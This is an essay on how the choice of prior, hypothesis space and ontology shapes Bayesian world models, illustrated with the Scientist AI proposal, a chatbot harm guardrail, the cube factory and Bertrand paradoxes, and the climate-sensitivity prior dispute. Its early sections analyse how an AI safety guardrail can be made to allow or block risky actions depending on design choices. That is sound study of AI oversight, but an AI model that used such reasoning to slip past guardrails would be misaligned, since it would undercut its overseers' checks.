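# Prior Choice, Hypothesis Spaces and Ontology as Design Decisions in Bayesian World Models

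## The three choices inside a Bayesian world model

A Bayesian world model is a weighted set of theories about what produces a system's observations. The weights are probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Statisticians have long built small models of this kind, for example to estimate how often a drug causes a side effect. Some AI researchers now want to build a very large one that could assign a probability to almost any statement about the world.

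Before any observation can count for or against a theory, a Bayesian world model needs three things: a starting probability for each theory (the prior), a range of theories it can represent (the hypothesis space), and the concepts that describe both the theories and the data (the ontology). A designer chooses these, or a training process sets them without anyone having decided. Statisticians have argued for generations over whether any rule can make the choice of prior neutral, and the same doubt applies to the hypothesis space and the ontology.

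For AI, the question has become practical because of a proposal called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody yet knows how to set a powerful AI agent's goals to avoid unwanted behavior, and proposes a system without goals that would only estimate the probability of statements. LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit developing the system, describes it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes its outputs as "fixed by the prior, model class, and data", with no influence from any preference about their effects. A critic can accept that description and still ask who chose the prior and the model class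 (another name for the hypothesis space). If those choices tilt the predictions, and people act on the predictions, then the judgement that the designers kept out of the system's goals may have entered its world model. The project's own non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges "valid concerns" about the ideal of perfect neutrality.

### How the machinery works

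A theory, or hypothesis, is a candidate description of how the world works that assigns a probability to every possible observation. For example, ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the theory "this coin is fair", but are certain under the theory "this coin has heads on both sides". The probability a theory assigns to the observed data is its likelihood. A theory with a high likelihood can still be improbable, since even a far-fetched theory can fit the data perfectly.

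That is why the prior comes in. The prior is the probability of a theory before the data count, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / P(D)

Here T is a theory and D is the data. P(T) is the prior, P(D | T) is the likelihood and P(T | D) is the posterior. P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every theory in the model. Dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors sum to 1.

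Suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads and the rest are fair. After a coin lands heads ten times in a row, the prior times the likelihood is 0.001 × 1 for the two-headed theory and 0.999 × 1/1,024 for the fair theory. These are nearly equal, so the posterior probability that the coin has two heads is about 51%. If the prior had been one in a million, the same ten tosses would have given a posterior of about 0.1%.

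To predict the next toss, a Bayesian model does not pick the winning theory. It averages the predictions of all the theories, each weighted by its posterior:

P(next | D) = sum over all theories T of P(T | D) × P(next | T, D)

With the one-in-a-thousand prior, this gives heads a probability of about 75%, between the fair coin's 50% and the two-headed coin's 100%. The averaging is a large part of the appeal for safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that when two explanations fit the data equally well and an action is harmful under only one of them, a system that settles on a single explanation may be confidently and arbitrarily wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the average to a vote in a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. That member may be in the minority, so the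 paper also studies a more cautious rule, which acts on a theory that is both plausible and alarming.

Neither rule can use a theory outside the hypothesis space, which is the set of all theories that the model can represent and give positive probability. If a theory has a prior of zero, Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood, so the posterior is also zero, whatever the data. The sum in P(D) runs only over theories in the space, so their posterior probabilities add up to 100% even if every one of them is false. Statisticians call the assumption that the space contains a correct theory realizability, and they call a model misspecified when that assumption fails. The safety bounds in the 2024 paper depend on realizability.

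Many theories explain the data using latent variables, which nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a bent coin or a person's intention. In Scientist AI, the fact that an author wrote a claim is an observation, while the truth of the claim is latent. Latent variables are part of the model's ontology, the set of objects, properties and variables that its theories and questions use. An ontology can lack something the model needs. For example, if coin tosses can be recorded only as "heads" or "tails", no theory in the model can describe a coin that landed on its edge.

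A small simulation that Bengio and colleagues ran for the 2024 paper includes all of these parts. An artificial agent faces a slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a known string of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden string of the same length determines how much each lever pays on average. If a payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes, which counts as harm. The hidden string is the latent variable, the hypothesis space holds all 1,024 possible strings, and the prior gives each one the same probability. A check that used the averaged prediction prevented every explosion when its limit was strict, but looser limits led to frequent explosions. The experimenters had drawn the hidden string at random from those same 1,024 strings. The correct theory was therefore always in the space, the prior matched the way the hidden string was chosen, and it was clear what counted as an explosion,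 but a designer can't assume any of this outside a simulation.

### Twenty uses without harm

A guardrail is a check that blocks an output or action when its predicted probability of harm is too high. It is one of the main uses that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI. In a hypothetical case, a companion chatbot has held 20 late-night counselling conversations with a lonely user, none of which did any harm, and it now proposes another. If the guardrail's limit is a 1% probability of harm, should it allow the conversation?

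We assume for now that every conversation has the same unknown probability of harm, the harm rate, independently of the others. Twenty harmless conversations would then occur 82% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and 36% of the time if it were 5%. The data are compatible with rates on both sides of the limit, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

One natural choice is the uniform prior, which treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The averaged prediction then follows Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of harmful uses and two to the number of all uses, then divides the first by the second. That gives 1/22, or 4.5%, and the guardrail blocks the conversation. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 100%. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys derived it from a rule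 meant to give the same answer on any scale of measurement. Using it amounts to adding a half and one instead of one and two, so the prediction is 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and the guardrail still blocks the conversation.

A designer who thinks that many actions never cause harm might put half of the prior on the theory "never harmful" and spread the other half uniformly over all rates of harm. The likelihood of 20 harmless uses is 1 under "never harmful". Under the uniform half it is 1/21, the average of (1 − rate)²⁰ over all rates. The posterior probability of the uniform half is therefore (1/21) / (1 + 1/21) = 1/22. Only that half allows any harm, and it gives the next use a 1/22 probability of harm. The averaged prediction is therefore 1/22 × 1/22 = 1/484, or about 0.2%, so the conversation goes ahead.

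| Prior | Predicted harm at the first use | After 20 harmless uses | Guardrail with a 1% limit | Harmless uses needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 4.5% | blocks | 98 |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 2.4% | blocks | 49 |
| Half "never harmful", half uniform | 25% | 0.2% | allows | 8 |

Someone could reasonably choose any of these priors to represent knowing little. Their predictions converge, and after a few hundred harmless conversations all three are below the limit. But from the 8th harmless conversation to the 98th, the decision depends on the prior, and for a rare and serious harm that may be the only period that matters.

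Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem because the count of events is zero. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice here. A well-known shortcut, the Rule of Three, puts a 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 15% for 20 uses. Winkler and colleagues argue that using such upper bounds to be conservative can backfire when the figures enter further predictions or decisions.

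Every theory in the model so far keeps the risk the same from one conversation to the next, but the risk may change. Under a new theory, the conversations are harmless up to the 25th and harmful every time after that, because their effect on the user builds up. Suppose this theory has a prior of 10%, and the remaining 90% is split evenly between "never harmful" and the uniform prior. After 20 harmless uses, the three scores are 0.1 × 1, 0.45 × 1 and 0.45 × 1/21, so the delayed-harm theory has a posterior of 17.5%. Its odds relative to the uniform prior have risen because the uniform prior fitted the data badly, but its odds relative to "never harmful" are unchanged because both fitted the data equally well.

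The prediction for the 21st conversation hardly changes (it is still about 0.2%), and the guardrail allows the conversation. If five more conversations pass without harm, the predicted probability of harm in the 26th is 17.7% when the delayed-harm theory is in the hypothesis space and 0.14% when it is not. If the theory is true and the 26th conversation goes ahead and causes harm, a model that includes the theory predicts a 99% risk for the 27th, while a model without it predicts 7%. Even after ten harmful conversations in a row, the model without the theory gives the next one only a 30% probability of harm, because it can explain the run only as bad luck at some constant rate. The cautious rule from the 2024 paper would not help that model, because the delayed-harm theory has a posterior of zero there.

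The ontology can matter more than either the prior or the hypothesis space. So far, "harm" has meant something like an injury or an acute crisis. Suppose that in three of the 20 conversations the user cancelled plans with friends to keep talking, and that a designer decides to count this kind of dependence as harm. The events are the same, but the data now contain three harmful uses out of 20. The uniform prior gives 4/22, or 18%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 3.5/21, or about 17%. The data now refute the theory "never harmful", so the designer who favored it is left with the uniform half of the prior and also gets 18%. All three priors lead the guardrail to block the conversation, so the choice of prior, which determined the decision before, no longer affects it.

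Sometimes the prior and the ontology are hard to separate. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that differ only in whether the harm variable stands for harm that occurred or harm that somebody recorded. As long as the recording works properly, both theories give the data the same probability, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data arrives. In the chatbot example, a harm missing from the log counts as harm only under the first theory, and a clean log doesn't help in choosing between the two.

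### Effect, justification and values

Saying that a designer's choice changed the result is different from saying that the choice was arbitrary, and both are different from saying that it built in her values. We can calculate whether a choice changes the predictions, and the answer depends on the data as well as the choice. After 20 harmless uses, replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior roughly halves the predicted risk, but with a 1% limit the guardrail blocks the next use under either prior.

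Whether a choice is justified depends on the reasons for it. Putting half the prior on "never harmful" would be reasonable if records of many comparable chatbot features showed that about half of them never hurt anybody, but not if the designer chose that figure so that the product could ship. The prediction is 0.2% in both cases, so readers can't infer the designer's reason from it. The delayed-harm theory also needs to be justified. Psychologists may have evidence that such effects build up over weeks, but they are unlikely to have evidence that the effects begin at the 26th conversation.

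A choice expresses values when it includes a judgment, explicit or implicit, about which outcomes are good or bad and how much they matter. The 1% limit expresses values because it sets how much risk is acceptable, and counting dependence as harm does too, at least in part. Bengio and colleagues agree in the 2026 safety argument that defining the harmful event is a normative decision that people should make, and they leave open whether designers can get it right. The disagreement is about the prior, which they intend to be neutral and to concern only what is true.

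A prior can still carry values. A designer might believe the half-and-half prior but fear a missed harm much more than a false alarm. She could lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%, and the guardrail would block the conversation, whose predicted risk is 0.2%. Or she could keep the limit and switch to the uniform prior, which would raise the predicted risk to 4.5% and also block the conversation. Switching the prior would misstate her beliefs and hide her caution, which others could see and dispute if she lowered the limit instead. Fornasiere and colleagues draw a similar line for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In their view, ordinary training on observations gives a classifier no preference, but artificially doubling the weight of one category does. Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend a prior that uses all the available information and a decision that takes account of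 the whole posterior. Their advice keeps the designer's fears out of the prior, but she still has to decide which information bears on this user and this chatbot.

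## Objective Bayesianism: rules meant to fix the prior

A designer who wants to keep her own opinions out of a prior could use a rule to choose it. Objective Bayesians believe that such rules can derive a unique, or nearly unique, reasonable prior from the available information. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who did much to develop this view in the 20th century, started from the consistency requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities.

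"Objective" here means only that observers with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups. The ball is under a particular cup, so a probability of 1/3 isn't a fact about the ball. But for an observer who knows nothing else, swapping the labels on the cups doesn't change the problem, and 1/3 each is the only assignment that stays the same under every swap. Few people dispute this for cups, but it is much harder to say which assignment is neutral for a continuous quantity, such as a length or a rate of harm.

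### Indifference and the cube factory

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to all possibilities when nothing is known that favors one of them. Laplace relied on it two centuries ago, and John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921. The probabilities it gives depend on which possibilities are listed. For a coin toss, "heads" and "tails" each get 1/2, but if someone adds "edge" to the list, each gets 1/3, which is far too high for the edge. Jaynes would reply that we know coins are thin and should have included that information. This is fair, but it means that someone has to write down everything relevant before the rule can be trusted.

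Laplace extended the rule to continuous quantities by treating every value as equally likely, which gives the uniform prior on the chatbot's harm rate. The rule now requires a choice of variable instead of a list of possibilities. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed how much the result depends on that choice. *Significance of cube factory paradox* quotes his original example, in which a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If we set the maximum edge length to 1 to simplify the arithmetic, what is the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most 1/2?

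A uniform prior on side length from 0 to 1 gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is at most 1/2. But the area of a face also runs from 0 to 1, and a side of at most 1/2 means an area of at most 1/4, so a uniform prior on area gives 1/4. Likewise, a uniform prior on volume gives 1/8. The three descriptions contain the same information about the same cubes, so a rule meant to give equal information equal priors has given three different priors.

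Averaging the answers, with a weight of 1/3 for each variable, gives 7/24, or about 29%, but this result still depends on which variables are in the list. In *Simplicity and indifference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that the principle gives equal probability to propositions that are similar in some respect, and that the tricky part is to explain which respect counts. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that the principle's validity remains undecided despite such puzzles, because nobody has proved either that a consistent mathematical version exists or that none can.

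### Jaynes's symmetries

Jaynes thought we should instead apply the principle of indifference to equivalent problems, and derive the prior from that. His method of transformation groups starts with a set of changes that would leave the problem the same, such as moving an object or changing the unit of length. We then look for a prior that has the same form after every such change.

He tried it on a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If a chord of a circle is drawn at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two ends are uniformly distributed on the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the center is uniformly distributed, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniformly distributed over the disc.

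Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question has a single answer because Bertrand didn't give the circle's size or position, so the answer must stay the same if the circle is slightly larger or slightly further to the left. If someone tosses long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it, a straw's direction shouldn't matter, so only the distance from its chord to the center does. If the circle's size doesn't matter either, the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q for some positive number q. This still allows both 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2). Only q = 1 also gives the same result when the circle moves, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the 128 that crossed it fitted the prediction closely.

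The philosopher Nicholas Shackel objected in 2007 that Jaynes had replaced Bertrand's problem with a narrower one. Bertrand asked about a chord drawn at random and didn't mention straws. A person who spins a pointer twice to pick two points on the rim also draws a chord at random, and will find a probability of 1/3. The experiment with broom straws confirmed only a prediction about straws. Jaynes's method works once we know which changes leave the problem the same, but that is what is disputed in Bertrand's puzzle.

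The method does better when the symmetry is obvious. Suppose we know only that a quantity is a length, and that we would reason the same way in inches as in centimeters. The prior density f must then satisfy f(s) = a × f(a × s) for every positive a, which makes it proportional to 1/s. Under this prior every doubling has the same probability, so 1 to 2 cm is as likely as 2 to 4 cm. The prior also removes the disagreement between side, area and volume. For cubes with sides between 3 and 5 cm, the probability of a side below 4 cm is 56% whichever of the three we use.

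But van Fraassen's factory has no smallest cube, so the total of 1/s down to zero is infinite, and statisticians call such a prior improper. To get an answer, somebody has to choose a smallest side. If it is 1/100, the probability that the side is at most 1/2 is 85%, and if it is 1/1,000, the probability is 90%. The answer no longer depends on which variable is used, but it now depends on a cutoff that wasn't part of the question.

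Jaynes argued in 1968 that complete ignorance about a rate θ leads to a prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Statisticians call it the Haldane prior, and it puts nearly all its weight on rates very close to 0 and 1. Jaynes's example was a chemical that may or may not dissolve in water, where one trial should almost settle whether it does. In the chatbot case, the predicted risk under this prior is the share of past conversations that were harmful. After 20 harmless conversations, or even one, that risk is zero (strictly, as a limit), so the guardrail allows the next conversation, which it blocked under the uniform and Jeffreys priors. Each of the three priors comes from a general rule for someone who knows nothing about the rate.

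### Maximum entropy and Williamson's defence

Some information isn't a symmetry. Suppose we know that a die has averaged 4.5 over a great many throws, where a fair die would average 3.5. Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n outcomes. If we know only the list of outcomes, H is highest when all the probabilities are equal, so the principle of indifference is a special case. For the die with an average of 4.5, the probabilities rise steadily from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six. Any other distribution with that average would be more concentrated and, in Jaynes's view, would add information we don't have.

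The maximum entropy rule needs a list of outcomes and the constraints. For a continuous quantity it also needs a base density m(x), and the formula becomes H = −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx. If we know only the range of the quantity, the distribution with the highest entropy is m itself. So for the cube factory, maximum entropy returns whichever prior we chose as the base, whether uniform in side length or in volume.

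Jon Williamson's *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) gives a modern version of the view, with three norms for a person's degrees of belief. They should obey the laws of probability. They should be calibrated to the evidence, so someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time should believe in heads to degree 0.7. Beyond that, they should equivocate sufficiently between the basic possibilities, which in practice means having high entropy. Under the calibration norm, a designer with records of many comparable chatbot features would have to use them, and would equivocate only over what the records leave open.

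This deals with the complaint that objective Bayesians ask people to forget what they know. The prior still depends on language, because Williamson's basic possibilities are those a person's language can express. Two people with the same evidence but different languages may therefore reach different probabilities. Williamson accepts this, and argues that a language people have found useful already carries information about the world. That seems right for the vocabulary of an established science, but it also means some of the information behind an "objective" prior comes from the choice of vocabulary.

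### Jeffreys's rule and reference priors

Harold Jeffreys had found a different way around the problem of variables in 1946. His rule computes the prior from the way the data will arise:

prior(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = the average over x of (d/dθ log P(x | θ))²

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", x is a possible observation, and I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data would distinguish θ from values close to it. For one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the slope of the log-likelihood is 1/θ after heads and −1/(1 − θ) after tails. We square each slope, weight it by its probability and add:

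I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which gives 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) for a rate θ. It is high near 0 and 1 because data distinguish rates of 1% and 2% much more easily than 50% and 51%. The uniform prior gives a harm rate below 1% a probability of 1%, while the Jeffreys prior gives it about 6%.

Suppose a second analyst describes the coin by its odds, or by any other function φ of θ. By the chain rule, each slope is multiplied by dθ/dφ, so √I is multiplied by the absolute value of dθ/dφ. Any probability density changes by this same factor when we change variables. The two analysts therefore have the same prior in different notation and make the same predictions, whichever scale they use. This resolves the contradiction in the cube factory.

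But the rule needs a sampling model, a full account of which observations could occur and with what probability. Van Fraassen's question doesn't include one, because nobody is measuring the cubes. Suppose we plan to measure the next cube with a ruler whose typical error is the same for every length. The Fisher information is then constant in the side, so the Jeffreys prior is uniform in the side, and the probability of a side of at most 1/2 is 1/2. If we plan instead to weigh the cube on scales whose typical error is the same for every weight, the prior is uniform in volume and the probability is 1/8. The probability changes with the planned measurement, even though the factory and the cubes are the same and we haven't measured anything yet.

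A Jeffreys prior can depend on the plan for when to stop collecting data. Suppose two testers watch the same 20 conversations with the chatbot, in the same order, and only the last one does harm. The first tester had planned to run exactly 20 conversations, so her Jeffreys prior is the one above, and she predicts a 7.1% risk for the next use. The second had planned to continue until the first harm occurred, so his Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), and he predicts 4.9%. Many Bayesians find this difference unacceptable because the testers' likelihoods are proportional, so under Bayes' rule the plan can affect the posterior only through the prior.

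Jeffreys's rule also behaves badly in some problems with several unknowns, which is one reason José-Miguel Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979. A reference prior is the prior under which we expect to learn the most from the data. Bernardo measured this by the average of log(posterior/prior), in the limit of unlimited data. In ordinary problems with one unknown, the result is the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, the statistician also has to say which one she cares about most. Someone who wants to know the average of a set of measurements can get a different prior from someone who wants the ratio of the average to the spread, even with the same sampling model and data. This is awkward for a world model that is supposed to answer any question from a single prior.

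### The prior on climate sensitivity

In climate science, the choice between two "ignorant" priors has affected published estimates of a quantity that matters to everyone. Climate sensitivity, S, is the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It depends on the feedback parameter, λ, which is the extra power that the Earth sends back to space for each degree of warming. To a good approximation S = F/λ, where F is the extra heating from the doubling, about 4 watts per square meter. This is the cube factory again, with a reciprocal in place of a cube. A prior that is uniform in S has this density in λ:

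p(λ) = p(S) × |dS/dλ| = constant × F/λ²

A prior uniform in S therefore concentrates at small values of λ, where warming is large. In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) compare a prior uniform in S with one uniform in λ, each running from 0.37 to 10 (in degrees for S and watts per square meter per degree for λ). With their value of 3.7 for F, the prior uniform in S gives a 57% probability to a sensitivity above 4.5°C before any data come in, while the prior uniform in λ gives it 5%. Annan and Hargreaves see no principled basis for the uniform prior in S, although most explicitly Bayesian estimates had used one.

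In 2005, David Frame, Myles Allen and colleagues argued that people who read a study expect to learn what it shows about a quantity, assuming no earlier knowledge of it, and that the prior should therefore be uniform in whichever quantity the reader wants to know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted the uniform prior in S for its 2007 report. Under that prior, the 2005 paper's 5–95% range for S extended to 11.6°C. A correction by Frame, Booth and colleagues (2014) raised the upper end to 14.5°C.

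The IPCC also restated a 2006 study by Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory using a uniform prior in S. The study's assumptions about errors had amounted to a nearly uniform prior in λ. According to Nic Lewis, an independent researcher and a party to the dispute, its original median was about 1.5 or 1.6°C and its 95% bound about 3.5°C. In *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* and the discussion below it, Lewis (2014) reports that the uniform prior in S raised the median to 2.4°C and the 95% bound to 14.2°C, about four times its original value.

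James Annan had already objected to the rule itself. In *Comment on Frame et al* (2006), he supposes that we measure a positive quantity X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. If we ask whether X is above 3, the rule calls for a uniform prior in X, and the probability is 2.3%. If we ask whether X⁴ is above 81, the rule calls for a uniform prior in X⁴, and the probability is 7.8%. Since 3⁴ is 81, the rule gives the same event two different probabilities. Annan also points out that a uniform prior expresses a definite opinion, because it makes a value between 10 and 20 ten times as likely as one between 2.5 and 3.5.

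He and Julia Hargreaves made the fuller case in a 2011 paper, showing that results under a uniform prior in S depend heavily on where the analyst cuts it off. If the data leave some chance that λ is close to zero, the likelihood levels off above zero as S increases, so a uniform prior without a cutoff would put infinite weight on extreme warming. Many estimates at the time gave more than a 5% probability to a sensitivity above 6°C. With priors based on expert opinion, or with a long-tailed prior that still favors moderate values, they found a 95% limit close to 4°C. They added that the difference strongly affects projections of economic losses, which use these distributions as inputs.

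In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) quotes their admission that there is "no prior that genuinely represents a state of complete ignorance", and concludes that a single probability distribution is the wrong tool for a problem with this much ignorance. She prefers methods that allow a range of probabilities, which would show how much the answer depends on the prior. But someone choosing whether to plan for 4°C or 6°C of warming would still have to decide how to use that range.

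Lewis instead used Jeffreys's rule, reanalyzing the 2005 paper with a Jeffreys prior for S and for the rate at which the ocean mixes heat downwards. At a sensitivity of 5°C and a moderate rate of mixing, this prior is less than a hundredth of its highest value. Lewis expects most climate scientists to call it ridiculous and to think that it rules out high sensitivity in advance. He replies that the prior's shape corrects for how informative the data are at different values of S, and doesn't express a belief about S. To support this, he shows that the profile likelihood, a method that uses no prior, gives nearly the same range. Compared with these results, the uniform prior raised the median by almost half and nearly tripled the 95% bound.

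That is good evidence that his prior adds little to the data of that one study. Annan and Hargreaves don't think a policymaker should believe the result, though, because a Jeffreys prior gives no probability to possibilities about which the observations are uninformative. They call this a "see no evil" approach. The objection matters here because the data are least informative about high sensitivity, which is also where warming would do the most damage. Ordinary Bayesian learning uses the posterior from old data as the prior for new data. Lewis accepts that his approach can't in general do this when the new data are of a different kind, because the right weighting depends on all the data together.

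The most thorough attempt to settle the question relied mainly on more evidence. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined the warming since the 19th century, the climates of the distant past, and "process" evidence about individual feedbacks such as those from clouds and ice. Annan and Hargreaves were among the 25 authors. They ran the calculation with both priors, and again without the process evidence (all figures in °C):

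| Evidence | Prior | Median | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | Uniform in λ | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| All three kinds | Uniform in S | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| Without process evidence | Uniform in λ | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without process evidence | Uniform in S | 3.7 | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

With all the evidence, the choice of prior hardly changes the lower end of the range and changes the upper end by 1°C. That is far less than the gap of more than 10°C in the restated 2006 study, which is consistent with the idea that strong evidence tends to override the prior. But the worst cases are judged by the upper end, where the gap grows to 1.7°C without the process evidence.

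Sherwood and colleagues used the prior uniform in λ for their main result, for physical reasons. The total feedback is the sum of six feedbacks. If each has a broad, independent prior, the prior on the total is also broad. To get a uniform prior on S, they had to assume that the six tend to cancel out, with a correlation of −0.83 between any one of them and the sum of the rest. Learning about ice would then change the estimate for clouds, though nobody has evidence for such a link. They also found that many different priors on the six feedbacks produce the same uniform prior on S but can lead to different posteriors, so "uniform in S" doesn't specify a single prior on the feedbacks. I think this is the best argument in the dispute, and it doesn't depend on any rule for representing ignorance.

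Lewis published a reassessment in 2022 that helps separate the effect of the prior from everything else. He kept the equations of the 2020 assessment and computed a Jeffreys prior for all the evidence together. With the original inputs, replacing the uniform prior in λ with this one raised the median by less than 0.1°C and the 95% bound by about 0.2°C. He then revised many of the inputs, such as the estimates of past temperatures, and the median fell to 2.16°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.55 to 3.2°C. *Climate Sensitivity*, a commentary on the climate website Skeptical Science, likewise attributes most of the difference to the choice of inputs. The argument continued in August 2025, when *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* answered new criticism, but by then the two sides disagreed much more about the evidence than about the prior.

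### Where the rules stop

Once a designer has settled on the variables, the sampling model and the question, Jeffreys's rule or Bernardo's gives her a prior that anyone can recompute and that she can't adjust to get the answer she wants. With a single unknown and plenty of data, the resulting posterior intervals also tend to contain the true value about as often as their stated probability implies. This may be neutral enough for routine statistical problems.

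A world model has to compare theories that don't share a sampling model. In the chatbot example, Jeffreys's rule can spread probability over the possible harm rates within the theory that the rate is constant. It can't determine how probable that theory is relative to "never harmful", or to the theory that harm begins at the 26th conversation, because it uses Fisher information, which only compares neighboring values of a quantity within one theory. Improper priors make the comparison worse. A prior with an infinite total can be multiplied by any constant, and the choice of constant changes the odds between theories.

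The principle of indifference gives each theory an equal share of the probability, so the prior depends on how the designer lists the theories. If she splits "harm begins late" into ten theories, one for each possible starting point, late harm gets ten shares instead of one. Simplicity priors, which give a theory less probability the longer its description is, are the best-known attempt to weigh theories in a way that doesn't depend on how they are listed.

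## Subjective Bayesianism: when evidence overrides the prior

Subjective Bayesians treat a prior as a person's opinion and don't look for a rule that fixes it. They permit any opinion that is coherent, which means roughly that it obeys the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey in England and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at this view separately in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person whose choices between actions are consistent in certain ways acts as if she had probabilities for events and values for outcomes.

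On this view, the designer who put half her prior on "never harmful" has broken no rule, and neither has a colleague who prefers the uniform prior. But a user of the chatbot then has no reason to rely on one of them over the other. Subjective Bayesians usually reply that the disagreement is temporary, because shared evidence will make their beliefs converge.

### Betting and coherence

The best-known argument for coherence concerns bets. Suppose a designer is 75% confident that a chatbot will harm someone this year and 30% confident that it won't. If her confidence sets the prices she will pay, she buys one bet for $75 that pays $100 if there is harm, and another for $30 that pays $100 if there isn't. She spends $105 and collects $100 whatever happens. These figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees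 a loss a Dutch book. If her two figures totalled less than 100%, a bookmaker could profit by buying the bets from her instead. Only figures that obey the laws of probability avoid a guaranteed loss, and a similar argument with conditional bets supports updating by Bayes' rule. Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, as Vineberg (2016) notes in *Dutch Book Arguments*, and philosophers have argued about what he meant it to show.

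One weakness is the link between confidence and betting, since someone who hates gambling may refuse a good bet on something she is sure of. Another is that a sure loss is a practical problem, and some philosophers want a reason for coherence that concerns truth, so they measure accuracy instead of money. Suppose we score the designer by the sum of her squared errors, where lower is better. Her figures of 75% for harm and 30% for no harm score 0.1525 if harm occurs and 1.0525 if it doesn't. The coherent figures of 72.5% and 27.5% score 0.15125 and 1.05125, so they are slightly more accurate either way.

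Neither argument helps much in choosing a prior. Suppose a designer considers every possible sequence of harmful and harmless conversations equally likely. Her probabilities are coherent, and no bookmaker can exploit them. But after 20 harmless conversations, or a million, she still gives the next one a 50% probability of harm, because under her prior past conversations are irrelevant to future ones. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed priors of this kind in the 1950s. Some subjective Bayesians accept this consequence and compare their theory to logic, which people can use to work out what follows from their premises but not to choose the premises. That position is consistent, but a designer still has to choose a prior, and it doesn't help her do so.

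### Rational disagreement on the same evidence

If any coherent prior is permissible, two people with the same evidence can hold different opinions without either being irrational. Philosophers call this view permissivism. Its rival, uniqueness, is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any claim. Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 by imagining two pills, one that makes you believe a claim and one that makes you believe its denial. If the evidence permits both beliefs, taking a pill at random seems as good a way to reach the truth as studying the evidence, since either belief would be rational. White thinks this is absurd and concludes that permissivism is false.

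*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) argues against Uniqueness. Paleontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is far-fetched that all their disagreements come from evidence only some of them have. Uniqueness also implies that there is one correct number for your confidence that more than 300 elephants exist, though no known principle could produce it.

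Schoenfield answers White that people have epistemic standards, ways of weighing evidence that they expect to lead to the truth. A Bayesian's standards are her prior and conditional probabilities. A random pill might give her a belief that conflicts with her standards, or it might replace them with standards she now trusts less. In both cases she expects to do better by studying the evidence. She can't justify her standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield argues that believers in uniqueness can't justify theirs independently either.

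Simpson (2017) argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* that appealing to standards doesn't remove the arbitrariness. *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* reconstructs White's arguments and concludes that they fail. In the talk *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggests that on some views the dispute has come close to being merely verbal.

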